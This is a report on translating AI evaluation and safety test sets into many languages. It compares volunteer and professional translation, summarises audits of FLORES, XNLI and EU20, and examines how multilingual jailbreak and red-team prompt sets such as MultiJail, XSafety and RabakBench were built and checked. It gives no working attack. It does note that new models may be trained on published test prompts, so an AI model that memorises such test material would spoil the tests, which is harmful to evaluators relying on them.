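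The problem had lasted about seven years before it became widely known. The contributor seems to have meant well, so a vandalism filter would have found nothing. Wikipedia lets anybody correct an article, but that only works if people who know the language read it. Someone who knew only English could follow these articles fairly easily and might mistake the odd grammar for authentic Scots. A ranking by number of contributions, such as Facebook's leaderboard, would have put the contributor near the top.

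Smaller languages are more exposed to both kinds of failure. If a language has five active volunteers, six pranksters can outvote them, and one confident person who doesn't know the language can write a large part of the text. Companies may also pay for less checking in these languages. Ellis writes that Facebook saved money by leaving "unsupported" languages without professional quality control. The first of these was Welsh, which the company chose largely because few people would see it.

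But some small languages have very committed volunteers. Haddad told Computerwoche that Welsh users had translated the site as quickly as speakers of the most popular languages. Lenihan read 96 discussions among the Irish translators, who argued at length about whether *fón póca* ("pocket phone") was too English a term for a mobile phone. These translators would probably have soon caught anyone who was inventing Irish words. The number of competent speakers who read one another's work probably matters more than the total number of speakers.

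### Machine translation and "no AI" labels

Machine translation lets people produce much more text in a language they don't know. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, and that a growing number of its articles seemed to come from machine translators. Kenneth Wehr, who managed the edition, had deleted most of it and eventually asked for it to be closed. As with Scots, nobody competent in the language was checking the articles, and the problem lasted until someone who was took charge.

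The Urdu experiment and the complaint from the survey of Steam's volunteers suggest that volunteers and paid workers have also submitted unlabelled machine translations in languages with plenty of speakers. Many fan translators now state whether they used AI, and they disagree strongly about whether anyone should use it.

In September 2026, Fiksdahl interviewed Mislav Repinac, a web designer who had never modified a game before, for *How Codex Translated The Witcher 3 Into Croatian*. Repinac used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to translate the menus in about half an hour and then the rest of the game. The whole job took around two days, while the ten fans who made the Turkish version needed more than six months.

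A Serbian translation already existed, but Repinac found the differences between the two languages distracting and disliked its translated character names. Codex let one player have a version that suited personal taste, which no volunteer team would have made on request.

Repinac could not have checked all of it in that time, since reading the game's 1.1 million words at 250 words a minute would alone take about 73 hours. While playing, Repinac noticed that some dialogue had the wrong grammatical gender, which is a visible error in Croatian. Errors that don't show in the Croatian text would be harder for Repinac to find, because the project began partly because the English books in the game were sometimes difficult to read. Repinac openly described the translation as personal and unfinished. The risk would come from someone else treating it as a checked text.

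Other fans advertise that they did not use AI. The English version of *The Legend of Xanadu*, a 1994 Japanese role-playing game, came out in October 2026, and its team stated that it had used no AI-generated text or code (Joshua, 2026, *The Legend Of Xanadu Gets English Fan Translation With No AI-Generated Code*). In November, a team of six released an English version of *Meremanoid*, an obscure PlayStation game, with a similar declaration. Another person had recently released an AI-assisted translation, apparently of the same game (Yarwood, 2026, *The Wait Is Over…*).

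Players can't reliably verify such a declaration from the finished text. It also doesn't show whether the translation is accurate, since people reversed the footprints in *Danganronpa 2* in 2017 without a chatbot. Evaluators would still have good reason to ask for one, because reviewers who work from the same machine draft may repeat its mistakes.

### Fifteen years to finish *Xanadu*

*Xanadu* also shows how long a volunteer project can take. Fenlon's *Finding Xanadu* (2026) traces it back to 2011, when a translator known as SamIAm bought the second game in the series and found a hacker, EsperKnight, to help. They extracted some of the Japanese text, and SamIAm began translating it. The game broke when EsperKnight tried to put the English into it. EsperKnight didn't know how to fix it and then got busy with a new job and a young family, so the project stopped.

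Elmer, a former professional game programmer, took over the hacking in 2015. The game's makers had mixed its text with its program code, so Elmer had to write tools to take the scripts apart and put them back together. In September 2016, Elmer hoped to release both games that year. The first came out ten years and one month later, and the second had yet to be released.

The delay did the game little harm, because a game from 1994 doesn't change while fans translate it. Safety tests go out of date much faster. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so a safety test set that took as long to translate as *Xanadu* would be older than the chatbots it was meant to test. Developers may train new models on published prompts, which makes the old test easier, and people who attack models keep finding new ways to phrase a request. Evaluators may therefore learn little about current models from a translation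 that arrives two years late, even if it is accurate.

A safety test should be much quicker to translate than a game, though, because it has far less text and requires no hacking. If the 315-prompt test averaged 20 words a prompt, it would have 6,300 words. The Turkish fans of *The Witcher 3* translated about 470 words per person a day, so two people working at that pace would finish a first draft in a week. Revision would take longer, and prompts need more care than most game dialogue, but the work should take weeks or months rather than years.

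Losing a key person is a more realistic danger. *Xanadu* stalled for years because one hacker got stuck and had other responsibilities. A project translating safety tests into a small language could stall the same way if its only reviser found a new job. Haddad thought replacing the top contributors when they moved on was harder than attracting hundreds of volunteers.

### Failures that nobody reports

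These cases can't show how often volunteer translation fails. When Haddad spoke to Computerwoche, Facebook had 56 translated versions and about 38,000 pieces of interface text. If every version was complete, volunteers had produced more than two million translations, and the press wrote about only a few bad ones. That tiny fraction is not a meaningful failure rate, because journalists are much less likely to hear about a privacy setting whose translation means the opposite of the English than about an obscene "Like" button.

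Abandoned projects are similarly hard to count. Fenlon could tell the story of *Xanadu* because the team finally finished, while many other teams have probably just stopped posting. To estimate how often translations are wrong, someone has to check every line in a random sample, including lines nobody has complained about.

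## Audits of translated and volunteer-made language data

Native speakers have checked the translations in several widely used AI test sets against the English, line by line. Most of those translations came from paid professionals, and their quality ranged from good to terrible. In Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, the checker accepted one sentence out of 50. So to be worth using, volunteers only have to do about as well as the professionals an evaluator could hire, who in some languages don't translate very well.

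### How professionals translated FLORES-101

Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) created FLORES-101, a collection of sentences for testing translation software, and described it in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*. They picked 3,001 sentences from the English versions of Wikinews, Wikijunior (children's books) and Wikivoyage (a travel guide), and paid translation companies to translate them into 101 languages.

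The translation process was more careful than most volunteer teams can manage. One company translated and edited the sentences, a program checked for obvious problems, and a second company assessed the translation. Its reviewers graded each error, such as bad grammar, an omission or a mistranslation, as minor, major or critical. The grades determined a score from 0 to 100, and any translation scoring below 90 went back to the first company to be redone. Forty-five languages needed retranslation, some more than once, and each language took about two months on average.

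All 101 published languages reached the passing score of 90, and about half scored above 95. But the researchers left out several other languages that never reached 90.

The most serious problem the program found was copying from online translation services, which the instructions had forbidden. Goyal and colleagues compared each translation with these services' output, using a version of BLEU. For languages that two services supported, they counted a sentence as copied if it scored above 50 against one service and more than 20 points lower against the other. If more than 10% of a language's sentences looked copied, the company had to redo the work before any reviewer saw it. A volunteer project could run the same check cheaply, though only in languages that an online service supports. The check might also wrongly flag an honest translator's sentence as copied if the sentence is short and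 has only one natural translation.

The reviewers found more mistranslations than any other kind of error, and few errors of grammar or punctuation. One mistranslation turned advice to wash one's hands instead of using sanitiser into advice to wash them with sanitiser. In the Spanish fan translation of *Danganronpa 2*, by contrast, most recorded errors were in spelling, grammar or punctuation. The professionals probably wrote more correctly than the fans, though the count for the game may also have missed some mistranslations.

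According to *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024), the reviewers assessed only a 20% sample, or about 600 of the 3,001 sentences. A language could therefore pass with mistakes in the other 2,400, which no second company had checked.

### One correct sentence in fifty

The collection has since grown to more than 200 languages and is now called FLORES+. Its makers kept the 90% requirement for the added languages. In *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), Taguchi, Mai and colleagues tested whether four of the translations met it. They recruited one native speaker each of Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani, all fluent in English and with some experience of translation. Each speaker compared the translations of the first 50 sentences with the English originals, labelled the errors, and graded their severity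 by the original FLORES-101 guidelines. A critical error, for example, distorts the meaning so badly that the sentence is unfit for use.

Goyal and colleagues had not published the formula behind their score, so Taguchi and colleagues had to make up their own. It gives three points for a correct sentence, two for one with minor errors, one for one with major errors, and none for one with critical errors:

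score = (3 × correct + 2 × minor + 1 × major) ÷ (3 × all sentences)

In Jinghpaw, one sentence was correct and 13 had critical errors. The reported score implies that 21 of the others had minor errors and 15 had major ones:

(3 × 1 + 2 × 21 + 1 × 15) ÷ (3 × 50) = 60 ÷ 150 = 40%

The team calculated a second score by subtracting one point for each minor error, five for each major error and ten for each critical error, then dividing by the number of words.

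| Language | Correct sentences out of 50 | Sentences with critical errors | Score per sentence | Score per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70% | 94% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64% | 86% |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40% | 71% |

The score depends heavily on the formula. A sample of 50 sentences of 20 words each, half of them correct and half with a single minor error, would score 83% per sentence and 97.5% per word. Asante Twi fails by one formula and passes by the other, so it may well have met the original standard. The other three languages fail by both.

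The exact figures are uncertain for other reasons too. The first 50 sentences aren't a random sample, and they probably come from only about 15 articles, because FLORES takes three or four sentences from each. With one checker per language, nobody can tell how much of a low score is due to strictness. But strictness can hardly explain critical errors in 13 of 50 sentences.

The scores also don't show what kinds of errors the checkers found, which differed greatly between languages. The South Azerbaijani checker marked spelling errors in 29 sentences and mistranslations in only four. Many of the spelling errors came from a missing invisible character that keeps two letters from joining, and a program could probably find and fix many of these. The Jinghpaw checker marked mistranslations in 22 sentences and omissions in 20, which no program could repair without retranslating the sentences.

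One of the English sentences says that police asked protesters to move back onto the pavement because they had to balance the right to protest against the traffic building up. In the Jinghpaw version, somebody tells people to move sideways and organise the houses that are blocking the way. A reader would suspect that something was wrong. One of the Japanese errors is harder to notice because the mistranslation is also a plausible insult. The English says that a photogenic politician was "more style than substance", while the Japanese says that the politician looked better in photographs than in real life.

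Some of the difficulty came from the English text. The Jinghpaw checker knew of no accepted term for a "pit stop" in motor racing or a "net point" in tennis, and the language has no native word for spring, because the region doesn't have four seasons. Even a better translator would have had trouble with these sentences. Choosing English prompts without such references could prevent some errors.

Faulty translations in a test can also make a worse model score higher. Taguchi and colleagues further trained an existing translation model on Jinghpaw stories, dictionary examples and other text. Its BLEU score for English-to-Jinghpaw translation rose from 13.1 to 21.2 on everyday dialogue but fell from 9.7 to 3.9 on FLORES+. This is probably partly because the stories and dialogues are closer in style to each other than to news articles. Still, a developer who looked only at FLORES+ would have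 rejected the improved model.

### Volunteers correct the professionals

Abdulmumin and colleagues checked the professional translations in FLORES for Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu. The checkers were unpaid volunteers, a mix of students and researchers with degrees in computing or linguistics, who worked in their native languages. They did revision in the full sense, comparing the translation with the English, looking for wrong meanings, omissions, additions and bad grammar, and correcting what they found.

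The table shows how many sentences they corrected in the two public parts of the collection. Developers use one part while building a system and the other to test it.

| Language | Development part (997 sentences) | Test part (1,012 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| isiZulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Xitsonga | no figure | 8.2% |

Three of the languages look fairly good. Only about one in 16 Northern Sotho sentences needed a correction, and the reviewers described most of the text as accurate. Some of the few errors were serious, however. For example, one sentence about a Caesarean section implied that a person called Nadia was both the baby and the patient.

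About a fifth of the isiZulu sentences needed correcting, even though isiZulu had passed FLORES-101's quality check. Taguchi and colleagues' per-sentence formula would still give 93% if four-fifths of the sentences were correct and the rest had only minor errors. Many of the isiZulu errors seem to have been small, such as three different ways of writing "January". A 90% score therefore does not mean that 90% of the sentences are right, and an evaluator who buys a translation with such a score should ask what it measures.

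In Hausa, the volunteers corrected nearly two-thirds of the sentences in the development part but only 7% in the test part. Abdulmumin and colleagues give no reason for the difference. Different professionals may have translated the two parts, or the volunteers may have become less thorough. The sentences they corrected in the test part needed about twice as many changes per word as those in the development part, as one would expect if they had fixed only the worst ones. In that case, many errors remain in the Hausa test part.

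The volunteers also suspected that much of the Hausa was machine-translated. They translated the English again with Google Translate and found few exact matches with the professional translations, but several of the same wrong word choices. Some of Google's new sentences were better than the professional ones. One professional translation rendered the American organisation Planned Parenthood as *Iyayen Tsararru*, roughly "planned parents". FLORES-101's program for detecting copies may have missed any machine-translated sentences because translators had edited them, or because Google Translate had changed since.

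It's unclear whether anyone checked the volunteers' corrections. A mistake in the paper shows why someone should. An appendix gives "I know them" in all four languages but swaps the Northern Sotho and Xitsonga sentences. Any speaker of either language would notice the swap, but most of the paper's readers don't speak either one.

### Using machine translation to find bad human translation

XNLI tests whether a language model understands how two sentences relate. If the first is "Somebody emptied the biscuit tin" and the second is "The tin is full", the correct label is "contradiction". The other labels are "entailment", for when the second sentence follows from the first, and "neutral". Professional translators translated the 5,010 English test pairs into 14 languages, and the test's makers copied each English label to the translations. If a translator wrote "refilled" instead of "emptied",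 the sentences would no longer contradict each other, but the label would still be "contradiction", so a model that understood the translation would be marked wrong.

Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, found a way to look for such errors without reading the languages. They had Google Translate produce a second version of the test from the same English pairs, then gave both versions to the same model. A model that is bad at Urdu should do badly on both versions, so if it does much better on the machine translation, the human translation may be faulty.

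They ran the comparison in two ways. In one, the model read the translations directly. In the other, Google Translate first turned both versions back into English, so the model's knowledge of Urdu no longer mattered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the languages. The model got 89.3% on the original English.

| Language | Human translation, read directly | Machine translation, read directly | Human translation, turned back into English | Machine translation, turned back into English |
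|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.8 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| French | 83.5 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 86.6 |
| Hindi | 77.2 | 82.1 | 79.2 | 85.1 |
| Urdu | 74.0 | 81.8 | 73.6 | 84.8 |
| Swahili | 72.7 | 77.3 | 71.9 | 83.6 |

Agrawal and colleagues measured the gap between the last column and the better of the two human figures at 2.0 points for Spanish and 2.9 for French, but 10.8 for Urdu and 10.9 for Swahili.

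Those gaps may be overstated, because back-translation can hide a machine's errors as well as a person's. Comparing only the versions the model read directly avoids this problem and shrinks the gaps to 7.8 points for Urdu and 4.6 for Swahili, which are still several times the gap for Spanish. Machine translations also tend to be more literal, which could make them easier for a model even when the human version is just as accurate.

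The researchers therefore also had native speakers label random samples of 200 pairs without relying on the English labels, and counted how often the new label matched the original. Guessing would produce about one match in three.

| Text | Labels that matched the original |
|---|---|
| English original | 90.5% |
| Hindi, human translation | 66.5% |
| Hindi, machine translation | 80% |
| Urdu, human translation | 60% |
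| Urdu, machine translation | 71% |

This is much stronger evidence. With samples of 200, each figure could easily be off by six or seven points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why the machine did better in both languages. Some mistakes were simple, as in one Urdu pair where the translator turned "a pretty scary day" into a beautiful day, apparently by translating "pretty" and forgetting "scary". Nobody relabelled the Swahili pairs, so the evidence against the Swahili translators depends on the model's scores.

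Bad translations had made the model look worse at these languages than it was. In Urdu, it scored 15.3 points lower than in English on the human translation and 7.5 points lower on the machine translation. Changing the translation therefore removed about half of the apparent weakness in Urdu, and a little over a quarter of it in Swahili.

The XNLI paper reports a check of its translations by relabelling, but only in French. The labels matched 83% of the time, compared with 85% in English, and the paper concludes that the translations lost no information. That conclusion was reasonable for the French, but the check did not cover the Urdu. The languages that are easiest to check are also those in which good translators are easiest to find.

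A project with volunteer translators could use the same comparison as a quick way to flag languages that need attention. It would not identify particular sentences, and it works only where machine translation is decent. A volunteer who had pasted in the output of the same translation service would get a perfect result, so the project should also check for copying.

### What automatic scores flag and miss

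Many test sets are translated entirely by machine. EU20 consists of five well-known English tests translated into 20 European languages with DeepL, an online translation service. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, audited it almost entirely with software.

One of their tools, xCOMET, is a neural network that reads the original and the translation and estimates the translation's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. ARC, which has short exam-style questions, had a median score of 0.97 or 0.98. HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the best continuation of a passage, had medians between 0.42 and 0.65 depending on the language. Longer texts generally scored lower, and HellaSwag has the longest texts.

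The team then asked three language models to mark errors, and counted an error only if at least two models reported the same general kind. Under this rule, 73% of the ARC items were error-free, compared with only 19% of the HellaSwag items. Most of the HellaSwag errors concerned meaning, and the models rated most of those as major. A project with money for only a few days of human revision would be wise to spend it on HellaSwag.

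Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both are neural networks trained on large amounts of text and may share blind spots. Thellmann and colleagues did not have people check the results on a large scale, and they say the scores can't guarantee that a translation keeps the full meaning or suits the culture.

One team compared three translations of MMLU, another exam-style test. One came from DeepL, one from ChatGPT, and the third from Google Translate with corrections by human editors. In all five languages compared, the unedited DeepL version had the highest median xCOMET score. In Romanian, for example, it scored 0.93 and the human-edited version scored 0.88. DeepL's translations may have been better. It's also possible that xCOMET gives higher scores to machine phrasing, in which case a volunteer who improved a machine's sentence could lower its score.

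Some of the worst faults were obvious without judging the quality of the translation. A separate check of the files showed that 327 of HellaSwag's 10,042 questions had empty answer options in at least one language, apparently because DeepL couldn't handle sentence fragments. A simple program that looks for empty fields is worth running on every translated test before anyone starts to revise it.

### Three thousand volunteers and one Zulu writer

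The largest volunteer effort of this kind is the Aya Dataset, which is separate from the later Aya set of red-team prompts. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people from 119 countries registered to help. They produced 204,114 prompts with answers in 65 languages, for training language models. Most of the material was original, and only 7,757 items were edited machine translations. The dataset is therefore better evidence about recruiting and checking volunteers than about translation.

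Contributors could write new examples, edit existing ones or rate other people's work. They earned two points for an original example and up to three for rating and editing someone else's, and a leaderboard showed daily, weekly and total scores. These points rewarded quantity. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic without understanding the format, pasting in part of a text as the "prompt" and the rest as the "answer".

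About halfway through the project, the organisers added a quality score, the average rating that a contributor's work received from others in the same language. They also encouraged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Contributors then submitted more examples, and the examples were noticeably longer. Longer examples tended to get better ratings, but the correlation was only 0.27, and the organisers note that length doesn't guarantee quality. A similar reward could do harm in a translation project, because a translator who expands a short red-team prompt into a polite paragraph changes the test.

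Raters approved about 81% of the volunteers' original examples, compared with about 50% of those from xP3, an older collection. This suggests the volunteers' work was much better than some of the data researchers were already using. However, the raters were contributors themselves, and nobody from outside the project checked a sample. Singh and colleagues also say there is no guarantee that someone reviewed each entry.

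Although 2,997 people volunteered, the median language had only 15 contributors, and in 12 languages five people or fewer wrote everything. Malagasy had 14,597 examples, while Kurdish had 79. Zulu and Sindhi each had one person who did all the writing and editing. Zulu has about 15 million speakers in South Africa alone, so the problem was recruiting volunteers and keeping them interested. Contributors were active for only about five days on average.

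Some volunteers stopped because of conflict rather than a loss of interest. The Burmese group began with 35 motivated people, but contributions stopped suddenly when civil war broke out. The coordinator for Armenian also had to leave because of a conflict. An evaluator who depends on a few volunteers in a country at risk of conflict needs a plan in case they all stop contributing at once.

The project's organisers picked 200 English prompts for testing models and machine-translated them into 101 languages. One prompt was "Which is a species of fish? Bleak or Weary". A bleak is a small freshwater fish, but the Spanish translation gave the options as "discouraged or tired". The organisers paid professional editors to correct the prompts in Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish. The prompts in the other languages may still contain this mistake.

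### Masakhane's speakers as checkers

Masakhane is a community that works on language technology for African languages. Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, describe how it grew to more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries in about a year. It had no entry requirements or fixed roles. Somebody who joined because they wanted school materials in their own language could learn to build translation software with help from more experienced members. Members communicated online and published their meeting notes, so people could miss a few weeks without losing track.

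The community produced translation systems with published test results for more than 30 languages, and speakers evaluated the output in about a third of them. Nekoto and colleagues argue that speakers should take part at every stage, because outsiders who collect data often can't tell whether it's valid. Their paper shows that such a community can recruit people and produce a lot of work, but it doesn't compare the quality of members' translations with professionals'.

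Masakhane used professional translators for its collection of translated news. *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (2022) reports that they translated between 5,000 and 8,000 sentences per language, which took one to four months. Native speakers then discussed the problematic translations, fixed them where they could, and ran automatic checks for misspellings, duplicates and sentences paired with the wrong translation. A coordinator kept in touch with the translators and checkers throughout. Safety evaluators with a small budget could copy this arrangement by paying for the first draft and asking a community of speakers to revise it.

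In some languages, it is difficult to find people who can write a translation. *Assessing Human Translations from French to Bambara for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a small trial in which non-professionals translated French aloud into Bambara, the most widely spoken language of Mali. Most of the available translators were students who couldn't read or write Bambara. The paper concludes that the method was workable for at least part of the collection, especially for simple texts that resemble speech. A safety project could also collect spoken translations, but somebody would still have to write them down and check them against the original.

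### Professional status or independent checking

Whether the translators were professionals can't explain most of the differences between languages in these audits. Professionals translated both the French and Urdu versions of XNLI, but the French version kept the meaning far better. Professionals also translated the Northern Sotho and Jinghpaw in FLORES. Some of the "professional" Hausa may have been machine-translated. In a language with little paid translation work, "professional" may only mean that a company paid the person to translate.

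Independent checking seems to explain more, but only if the checker is competent. FLORES required outside review for every language, yet the Jinghpaw translation passed despite its errors. A company that struggles to find a competent Jinghpaw translator will probably struggle to find a competent reviewer too, and a client who can't read the language won't know that either has failed. Capable speakers with no stake in the original contract, some of them volunteers, found the errors by comparing the text with the English.

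The evidence for this is limited. No audit measured the same translation before and after an independent check, so nobody knows how many errors the FLORES reviewers prevented. None compared volunteers and professionals on the same sentences either. The comparison of Spanish game translations did find far fewer noticeable errors in professional work, so training and experience probably matter more in languages with an established translation profession. Researchers may also be more likely to audit languages in which they already suspect problems, which would make professional translation look worse than it usually is.

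Evaluators could check their own translations by asking a speaker of the target language from outside the project to compare 50 randomly chosen prompts with the English. If 5% of the prompts had the wrong meaning, the sample would include at least one of them about 92% of the time. The check would take perhaps a day and would be equally useful for paid and volunteer translations.

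## How existing multilingual safety sets were translated and checked

People have usually checked at least some of the prompts in multilingual safety sets, but the quality figures in the papers often measure something other than the translation. For example, a figure of 0.70 may measure how well annotators agree on whether a text is insulting, not whether the Tamil version means the same as the original.

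Of the 37 collections that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, only two consist entirely of translations from English. Eight contain only text by native writers, two contain only synthetic text, and the other 25 mix these methods.

### Native speakers and proofreaders in 2023

MultiJail is a much-cited set of 315 prompts in English and nine other languages, introduced by Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They took 15 prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from Anthropic's collection of red-teaming conversations. They used only the first sentence of each conversation, which may have made some prompts harder to translate. If a conversation began "I want to clean out the office biscuit tin", a translator might need the next sentence to tell whether the writer planned to wash the tin or steal the biscuits.

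Native speakers translated the prompts with instructions to preserve the meaning, and a separate group of native speakers checked a random subset. The team aimed for a pass rate above 97%, which would allow up to nine faulty prompts per language. Its description of the check doesn't include the size of the subset or the pass rate the translations reached.

The size of the checked subset matters because a small one can easily miss errors. If checkers read 30 prompts in one language, all 30 would have to pass for the pass rate to exceed 97%. This would happen about one time in five even if 5% of the full translation were wrong.

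*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes XSafety, a set of 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages. The researchers took 2,600 of the prompts from a Chinese collection and 200 from an English one, so most of the English version is itself a translation. They first removed prompts closely tied to China.

Google Translate produced the drafts, and professional translators from a data annotation company proofread them twice, changing 15.5% of the text in the first round and 3.4% in the second. The researchers then inspected a random 10% of the data and passed more than 99% of that sample.

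The two rounds allow a rough estimate of how many faults remained. Suppose the percentages refer to prompts, N% of the drafts were faulty, and each round caught the same share d of the faults that were still there:

first round: N × d = 15.5

second round: N × (1 − d) × d = 3.4

Dividing the second equation by the first gives 1 − d = 0.22, so each round caught about 78% of the faults. It follows that N was about 20 and that about 1% of the prompts were still faulty after both rounds, which agrees well with the final inspection.

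However, the estimate leaves out any misreadings the proofreaders shared. Some changes weren't corrections, because Wang and colleagues had asked the proofreaders to adapt prompts that didn't express the intended harm in the target culture. It is also unclear from the account of the inspection who read the Bengali or the Arabic.

The proofreading cost 3,000 US dollars for 25,200 translations, or about 12 cents each for both rounds together. Even if the company had passed all the money on to proofreaders earning 5 dollars an hour, they would have had only 43 seconds per prompt in each round. That is enough to read a short prompt beside its original but leaves little time to look anything up.

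### Keeping Singlish rude in three languages

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes RabakBench, a test set originally in Singlish. Singlish is an English-based creole spoken in Singapore that mixes in Malay, Tamil and Hokkien, a Chinese language. The set tests filters that sort text into safe and unsafe, so the Chinese, Malay and Tamil versions have to be as rude or threatening as the Singlish.

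The 1,341 Singlish texts include comments from local web forums, requests based on such comments, and texts that language models wrote to expose filters' mistakes. A human reviewer removed generated texts that made no sense or didn't fit local usage.

According to Chua and colleagues, most ordinary translation models either clean up offensive text or mistranslate local slang. A mild example is *kiasu*, which describes somebody who is overly competitive for fear of missing out, so translating it as "ambitious" would turn a complaint into a compliment.

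The team held workshops at which language professionals based in Singapore produced 20 model translations for each language. The reported averages imply that five people took part per language. They worked in three rounds:

1. They read translations by three language models and selected the best ones, or wrote their own if none captured the meaning and tone.
2. They compared the two leading machine translations with the ones people had written, and chose up to two.
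3. They chose the better of the two finalists.

Machine translations won for nine of the 20 Chinese texts and nine of the Tamil ones, but only two of the Malay ones. The Malay professionals often replaced standard spellings with colloquial ones to preserve the tone. A volunteer who "corrected" those spellings, by hand or with a spell-checker, would make the translation worse.

The professionals' choices overlapped more in each round. Overlap was the number of translations that two people both chose, divided by the number that either chose. By the third round it averaged 67% for Chinese, 60% for Tamil and 54.5% for Malay. People choosing between two translations at random would agree half the time, so the Malay professionals agreed little more often than chance. The winning translations may still have been good, because if both finalists were good, the choice was mostly a matter of taste.

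Chua and colleagues then gave four language models the example translations and compared the results using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, up to a maximum of 100. The software compared each Singlish text with its translation and with a back-translation by the same model. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did best overall and translated the whole set.

Finally, a second group of language experts rated 200 randomly chosen machine translations from 1 to 5, along with the professionals' 20 examples. The table compares their ratings with GPT-4o mini's back-translation scores.

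| Language | Back-translation similarity | Rating of machine translations | Rating of professionals' examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 77.1 | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| Malay | 80.1 | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| Tamil | 80.5 | 2.49 | 3.30 |

Tamil had the best back-translation score but by far the worst human rating. A model may be good at recovering the Singlish from its own Tamil even when that Tamil is clumsy. Comparing the Singlish and Tamil directly wasn't a reliable check either. GPT-4o mini's translations scored only 29.5 points, but the professionals' examples scored only 30.8, so the software probably handles this language pair badly.

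The human ratings have limits too. Chinese had five raters, but Malay and Tamil had only two each. Chua and colleagues suggest that the Tamil raters were strict, and note that Tamil has no direct equivalents for many of the Hokkien and Malay words in Singlish. Strictness can't easily explain why the machine translations scored 0.8 points below the professional ones in Tamil. The average ratings also don't show how many texts lost their insult or threat in translation.

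Such losses are hard to find in the finished set because the team copied the safety labels from the Singlish texts to the translations. If GPT-4o mini turned an insult into a polite remark, the Tamil text is still labeled "insult".

### What an agreement of 0.70 measures

The summary of the RabakBench paper reports "0.70-0.80 inter-annotator agreement". Readers could easily take this for a measure of translation quality, but the 0.70 matches a figure from an earlier stage, when people and language models labelled the original Singlish.

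Six people fluent in Singlish labelled 50 texts for six kinds of harm, such as insults, violence and self-harm. The team tested six models on the same texts and chose the three whose labels best matched the human labels. Those three models then labelled the whole set by majority vote. The three models' individual agreement scores with the human consensus were 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68.

These figures are values of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

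kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each label 20% of the texts as insults. If they chose those texts at random, they would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the texts. If they actually agree on 90.4%, kappa is (0.904 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.70.

That is respectable agreement about a subjective question. But it would have been exactly the same if every Tamil translation had been blank.

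### Cheap translation and a small human check

Al Sahili and colleagues, whose machine-translated set covers 11 languages besides English, chose their translation model mainly by output format and price. A language model wrote three versions of the translation instructions, and the team tried each with five other models on 70 Thai items. They checked whether the output had the right structure, kept the numbers in mathematical problems and contained anything that looked like a refusal. None of these checks would have detected a change in meaning, such as a biscuit tin being refilled instead of emptied.

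With the chosen instructions, GPT-5.1 produced valid output for all 70 items and GPT-5-mini for 68. The team chose GPT-5-mini because it would translate the whole collection for about $97 instead of $145. In two of the seven source collections, 978 translations failed the format checks. Another model retranslated these from the English, so that gaps in the first attempt wouldn't carry over. After several attempts, only four were still missing.

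The whole job involved about 23,000 translations, roughly as many as XSafety, whose proofreading cost 3,000 dollars. The two sets differ in languages and text length, but the difference in cost is so large that checking is clearly more expensive than drafting. A project with free volunteers would save the most money by asking them to revise translations.

Al Sahili and colleagues plan a human check of 15 items per language, or 165 translations, ideally with two bilingual reviewers for each. Ten of the 15 items are safety prompts and five are math problems. If 5% of the safety prompts in a language had the wrong meaning, a random sample of ten would miss them all about 60% of the time. The check could reveal a disastrous translation like the Jinghpaw one in FLORES+, but it is too small to show that a translation is good.

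### Translating a prompt or moving it to another country

Even an accurate translation can leave a prompt in a foreign setting. A request about an American government agency can be translated correctly into Korean, but few people in Seoul would make it. Transcreation moves the request to a local setting, which makes it more realistic but harder to compare with the original.

de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *RTP-LX*, used transcreation for a set in 28 languages. They started with 1,000 English prompts from Reddit, an American discussion site. Each was the beginning of a sentence that either was toxic itself or had a toxic ending. Professional translators who were native speakers received the endings as well, so that they could see what the writer had meant.

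The translators could replace American references with the closest local equivalent. In Haitian French, for example, George Washington could become Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian Revolution. The translators left many references, such as Donald Trump, unchanged because people in other countries knew them too. De Wynter and colleagues don't know how many sentences the translators adapted, so nobody can use the set to compare adapted prompts with literal ones.

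For most languages, the team also collected 50 to 100 prompts that had no English original. These had to be hard to translate into English, contain no openly offensive words, and touch on something sensitive in the local culture. A question about the role of a monarch is harmless in most countries, but the answer could offend people in Thailand, where criticising the royal family can have legal consequences. Volunteers who know their culture well could write such prompts without being expert translators.

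Annotators rated the prompts and some possible endings for toxicity and seven specific harms. Their average agreement was 0.62 on a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between "none" and "severe" as worse than one between neighbouring grades. Like RabakBench's 0.70, this score measures agreement about harm.

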